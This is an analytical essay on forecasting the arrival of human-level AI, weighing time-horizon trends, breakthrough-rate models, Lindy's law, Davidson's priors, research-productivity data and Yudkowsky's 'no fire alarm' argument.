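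These figures give very different dates depending on whether progress is measured in hours or in doublings. If the goal is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the 16 or so hours AI gained in the three years since GPT-4 are less than 1% of the distance. At a constant number of hours a year, the remaining 1,984 would take 372 years, which happens to match the result of Hanson's survey. But the horizon has been growing exponentially. It doubled about eight times in those three years, and only seven more doublings separate 16 hours from 2,000. Recent estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months, so the rest would take a little over two years.

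Doublings fit the record much better, so the second calculation is the better forecast of the horizon, but it is a much weaker forecast of human-level AI. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a member of METR's staff, explains that the tests consist of software and machine-learning engineering. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a worker, and nobody knows which horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats the horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder as much more uncertain than the corresponding coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. The uplift reported in surveys of Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. Employees probably overestimate it, but the rise is real unless their bias grew a great deal over that time.

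The doubling time also depends on spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the horizon as a result of growing computation and applies OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which imply slower growth. Under those projections, an AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is longer for longer tasks and for higher reliability.

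Epoch AI's index covers more kinds of tests. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and it had earlier estimated that progress became about 90% faster in spring 2024. If the index measured distance to human-level AI, a single increase of that size would cut 380 years to 200. The pace would have to keep growing to bring the date within a few decades, but the index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024. No score on the index marks human level, so it can't show whether 20 points remain or 200.

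Forecasters have mostly expected too little from these measures. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Redwood Research had expected progress in 2026 to be somewhat slower than in 2025, but now expects it to be much faster. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier.

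This is good evidence that progress has not stayed at the pace Hanson's experts remembered, at least in the subjects the tests cover, but much weaker evidence about how far AI still has to go. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, the head of a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents warned that people wrongly take rising scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs, when real use depends on much besides capability. The tests also leave out some of the subfields Hanson's experts thought had moved least. An AI could finish a year-long software project and still be worse than a child at picking up unfamiliar objects, and METR's measure would not capture that weakness.

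## Forecasts that depend on future breakthroughs

Time horizons and test scores show how fast current methods are improving. They can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive if current methods will never reach it, because the date would then depend on when somebody makes one or more missing discoveries.

Some people conclude from this model that human-level AI must be far away because nobody knows how to build it, while others conclude that it could come in any year because a single good idea might be enough. Both conclusions are consistent with the model, depending on how often such discoveries come. If human-level AI needs two more discoveries and one comes every five years on average, the average wait is ten years. If one comes every century on average, it is 200 years.

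### Researchers who think something is missing

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to build a different kind of AI at his start-up AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that these models aren't a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

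凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) summarizes the reasons LeCun gave again in Seoul in October. He said that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but that most events in the physical world are much harder to predict than language. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun wants AI to learn "world models", which predict the consequences of actions. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports another of his arguments, which compares amounts of data. He estimates that a person would need 400,000 years to read what a typical language model learns from, but that a four-year-old has taken in even more raw data through sight and touch.

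The report from Seoul gives no date for human-level AI, and the argument that language models are a dead end doesn't imply one. If that argument is right, progress in language models doesn't show that human-level AI is near, but world models could work in three years or in fifty.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also thinks something is missing, but he gives a timeline. He told Axios that AGI was five to ten years away and would need "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs", according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. He repeated that number at Davos in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026). In a Bloomberg interview, he said it might take "a small handful, less than five", and gave even odds that transformers alone would be enough. He defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities. One test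 he proposes is whether an AI trained only on pre-1911 knowledge could work out general relativity, which almost no human could do.

His estimate of the time left until human-level AI has shrunk much faster than time has passed. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists his estimates as five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and two or three years that October. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In April he still listed continual learning (the ability to keep learning from new experience), memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved.

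His forecasts are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. He has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. Both men also run organizations that are betting on their views. Still, they agree that today's systems lack something important, though they don't agree on a date.

### How often breakthroughs come

A simple way to forecast an arrival date is to count past breakthroughs and assume they will keep coming at the same average rate. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* counts three in 14 years, or one every 4.7 years: AlexNet (the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012), then the transformer, then large language models.

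If breakthroughs come at random at a constant rate, the gamma model's formula applies. At one every 4.7 years, the field can expect 2.14 of them in the next ten years. The chance of at least one more is then 1 − e^(−2.14), or 88%, and the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−2.14) × (1 + 2.14), or 63%. Different ways of counting give very different results:

| What counts | Average gap | One more within 3 years | One more within 10 years | Two more within 10 years | Four more within 10 years |
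|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three since 2012 | 4.7 years | 47% | 88% | 63% | 17% |
| Only the two after AlexNet | 7 years | 35% | 76% | 42% | 6% |
| The same three, counted since 1967 | 20 years | 14% | 39% | 9% | 0.2% |

The first row's count is certain to include at least one breakthrough, because its 14 years begin with AlexNet. The second row corrects for this bias by leaving AlexNet out of the count. The third row counts all three breakthroughs but starts in 1967, the date Scott Alexander gives for networks with several layers. This adds more than four decades in which nothing on the list happened.

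Three events are also too few to estimate a rate well. Even if the rate has been constant since 2012, a standard 95% range for the average gap runs from 1.6 to 23 years. The chance of another breakthrough within ten years could then be from 36% to more than 99%.

The definition of a breakthrough matters at least as much. The three-in-14 count treats the transformer and large language models as separate breakthroughs, although the second grew out of the first. Merging them would lower the count, and adding reasoning models would raise it. Readers of Astral Codex Ten also disagreed about whether continual learning requires a breakthrough. One thought it would need an architecture that language models don't have. Another thought it was more a matter of cost and practicality, because models already learn during training and companies stop the process before release.

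Even a reliable count of breakthroughs would predict only when the next one will come, and that one might not be the one that human-level AI requires. None of the three since 2012 produced human-level AI. If only one in four breakthroughs of that size provides what is missing, the average wait for one that does rises from 4.7 years to almost 19, and the chance of getting it within ten years falls from 88% to 41%. Another idea as big as the transformer might not be enough either, since the gain from the transformer was equivalent to only three or four years of growth in computing budgets.

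Hassabis's latest date would be hard to meet at the rates in the table. The fastest rate gives a 47% chance of getting the needed breakthroughs within three years if AI needs one more, and a 14% chance if it needs two. Anyone who expects two by 2029 has to think that discoveries are speeding up, or that researchers have already made much of the progress toward those two.

### Alexander's case against a comfortable delay

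In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander took on people who say that language models can never become AGI and conclude that AGI isn't worth worrying about yet. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he accepts their premise for the sake of argument and denies that the conclusion follows. He lists these landmark discoveries on the way to today's language models:

| Date | Discovery |
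|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Multilayer perceptron, a network with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | Transformer and large language model |
| 2022 | Training from human feedback, and chatbots |
| 2024 | Reasoning in steps, with more computation per answer |

He treats the list as an evolutionary tree and asks how far back AGI would branch off. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun thinks the field took a wrong turn with language models, so he would still place AGI on the deep-learning branch. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. On either view, AGI would use most of what researchers have learned.

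Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will last about t more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects an equally revolutionary idea in about nine more, and one as big as deep learning in 16. He gives a 25% chance that the first arrives within three years and a 25% chance that the second arrives within five.

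The formula behind these figures is

chance within s years = s/(s + t)

With t = 9 and s = 3, the formula s/(t + s) gives a probability of 3/12, or 25%. Over ten years, it gives 53% for an idea as big as the transformer and 38% for one as big as deep learning.

The rule's results in earlier years show that a single gap is a poor basis for an estimate. In 2009, 42 years after the previous landmark on Alexander's list, the rule would have given even odds of a new one by 2051 and only about a 2% chance of one within a year. Deep learning arrived the next year. In 2018, one year after the transformer, the rule would have given even odds of another idea that big by 2019, but by Alexander's count none has come since. The expected wait also grows with every year that passes without a breakthrough. If nothing has arrived by 2035, the median wait will be another 18 years.

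Alexander regards the rule as an upper limit on the wait, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems will increasingly help them. He also expects a new idea to spread quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale, and they could now give a promising method enormous computing power immediately. Such a fast spread is plausible if the new method can use the kinds of data and chips that companies already have. A system that has to learn by acting in the physical world might first need years of data that nobody has collected.

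His last argument doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He thinks companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalls, he expects them to spend a few confusing months trying the proposals they already have, after which progress will continue from where it stopped. So he thinks extrapolating current trends may give the right date even if language models never become AGI.

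The history of neural networks supports only half of this. The next big idea may already exist and be out of fashion, as neural networks were in most of the field for decades before they took over. But a good idea can also go unused for that long. The second and third entries on Alexander's list are forty-three years apart. Companies now have much more money and computing power for testing old ideas, which could shorten such a gap, but "a few months" is a guess.

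Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't make AGI distant. Anyone who cites that need as a reason for calm has to explain why the next discovery will take much longer than the last few. His 25% estimate is less well supported, because it relies on a single gap between discoveries and assumes that an idea as big as the last one would be enough to reach AGI.

### Estimating the rate from years of failure

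If human-level AI depends on a discovery unlike any so far, nobody has a past rate of such discoveries to extrapolate. The only direct evidence is the record of failed attempts to build it since 1956, which Davidson used in his 2021 report to estimate the yearly chance of success.

His model counts each year as a trial. The forecaster starts with a chance of 1/N for the first year and lowers it after every failure. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is

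1/(N + n/v)

The larger v is, the less each failure lowers the estimate. Davidson mostly uses v = 1, which reduces the rule to 1/(N + n).

The best-known version, from Pierre-Simon Laplace, sets N at 2, which means even odds of success on the first trial. After 64 years without success, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66, and the chance within 16 years, by 2036, is 20%. Davidson rejects this version because it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten years of research, and ambitious projects almost never succeed that fast.

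He chose a lower starting chance by looking at other kinds of difficult projects. For example, he listed 11 major goals in science and technology that researchers eventually reached, and the median time to reach them was 75 years. He settled on a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He considered the evidence for all of these fairly weak. A starting chance of 1 in 300 gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

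The same rule, brought forward to the end of 2026, gives these results:

| Chance assumed for the first year | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's yearly estimate from 50% to 1.4%, but lower the central estimate only from 0.33% to 0.27%. A forecaster who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence after 70 years. Davidson concluded that someone whose estimate for 2036 was below about 5% must be pessimistic mostly because they believed AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, not because of the failures.

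Calendar years may be the wrong unit for trials, so Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or in the computation used to develop AI. Both were growing quickly, so these definitions gave many more trials before 2036, and the central estimate rose from 4% to 8% using research and to 15% using computation. His overall estimate of 8% combines these versions, and other inputs he considered plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

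Alexander's formula is a special case of Davidson's. With N and v both set to 1 and failures counted from 2017, the rule gives 10/19, or 53%, for the next ten years. Davidson's central inputs give 2.6%. Alexander is forecasting a new paradigm and Davidson is forecasting AGI itself, but both update on failure in the same way, so the gap between their answers comes from their inputs. Setting N to 1 also makes success certain in the first year, which is why Alexander's version gives such strange results soon after a discovery.

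Hanson reviewed Davidson's work in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (December 2020). He begins by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to dig for them. The assumptions matter in Davidson's work because the starting chance largely determines the result.

The main objection is that the model leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is improving. Davidson did this on purpose, to find out what a reasonable person would believe before looking at that evidence, and he acknowledged that some people consider it the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It now probably makes them too low. The model is still a useful starting point, but it gives the same answer for 2026 whether the best AI can finish 16 hours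 of software work or none at all.

### Whether the rate stays constant

All these calculations assume a steady supply of discoveries, at least per trial. Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and their colleagues tried to measure that supply in October 2026. They took 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated every distinct noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. An idea is stable in a year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten the next. It is new when it first becomes stable and dead after three years without being stable, though a dead idea can come back.

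The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then declined each time. Lu, Bao and colleagues also fitted S-shaped curves to the number of ideas in use. Each breakthrough raised the curve's ceiling, but the number of ideas later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. That number has already begun to bend downward in the large language model period. Structural biology went through similar cycles after two breakthroughs.

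Their explanation is that success draws researchers away from other work. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, and more than half of the 918,862 recorded moves between subfields were into AI. Attention also became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient for the most prominent keywords, flat for decades, rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. If the next breakthrough has to combine ideas from outside the current approach, a field where everyone works on language models may be running out of the ideas it needs.

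This is a good reason to doubt that more researchers automatically means more breakthroughs. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas. The measure can count a new product name as an idea, and it misses new ways of using old words. Like citation counts, it also misses whatever companies keep secret. The latest decline is the least certain part of the evidence. Lu and Bao's group say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion, and their data come from a December 2025 snapshot, when databases were probably still missing some of that year's papers. Those missing papers would make it harder for recent words to qualify as stable.

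More importantly, they measured the supply of ideas, not the time between breakthroughs. The three breakthroughs they count came in 2012, 2017 and about 2022, so the gaps haven't grown. Two gaps can't establish a constant rate, but the data don't yet show breakthroughs becoming rarer.

Other research suggests that ideas get harder to find. Lu and Bao's group cite estimates that research productivity across the economy was halving about every 13 years before language models gave it a recent boost. If that applies to breakthroughs in AI, research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep breakthroughs coming at a constant rate. AI research has grown faster than that, but it can't keep doing so indefinitely with human researchers. Davidson calculated that growth of 12.9% a year until 2100 would make about 5% of the world's population AI researchers.

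If research effort stopped growing today while productivity kept halving every 13 years, the expected number of future breakthroughs would be finite. It would equal today's yearly rate times 13/ln 2, or about 18.8 years of breakthroughs at the current rate. That means about four more if breakthroughs now arrive once every 4.7 years on average. At a current rate of one every 20 years, the expected number is 0.94, and there is a 39% chance that no more would ever come. So the breakthrough model can support a wait of centuries or longer, but only for someone who believes that breakthroughs are already rare or soon will be. If AI systems take over much of the research, effort could grow far beyond what people alone could supply, and the rate of breakthroughs might rise instead.

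### Discoveries that nobody can date

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can forecast this kind of discovery. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to leading scientists in the field. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% sure that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first nuclear pile. In 2021 Yudkowsky also objected to forecasts based on how much computation a brain uses. He thought a machine built differently would use computation differently, so the brain's figure couldn't determine when human-level AI would arrive.

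These examples are a problem for Hanson, who relies on experienced researchers' judgment that AI isn't close. Few people in 1901 knew more about flying machines than Wilbur Wright. If human-level AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, long experience with existing ideas may not help anyone predict when someone will have it.

But Yudkowsky chose cases in which experts were too pessimistic. A reader on MetaFilter, a discussion site, replied that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive." To learn anything from the feeling that a technology is decades away, a forecaster also has to count the technologies that seemed decades away and did take decades to arrive.

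Suppose 90% of technologies that are within five years of arriving seem decades away to experts, as do 99% of all other technologies. A forecaster who starts with a 5% chance that AI will arrive within five years, and then learns that it seems decades away to experts, should lower that chance only to about 4.6%. Yudkowsky's examples therefore show that the experts' impression is a poor reason for confidence that AI is far off, but they aren't a reason to think that it is near.

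Forecasters can also give a discovery a probability without knowing when it will happen. Nobody can say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know its chance of decaying in the next year precisely because they have observed enormous numbers of identical atoms. AI forecasters have at most a handful of past breakthroughs to learn from, and they disagree about which ones to count. They can still reject a forecast that rules out human-level AI in the next ten years merely because a discovery is missing. But to choose between a 5% chance and a 50% chance, they need evidence about what is missing and how hard it is to find.
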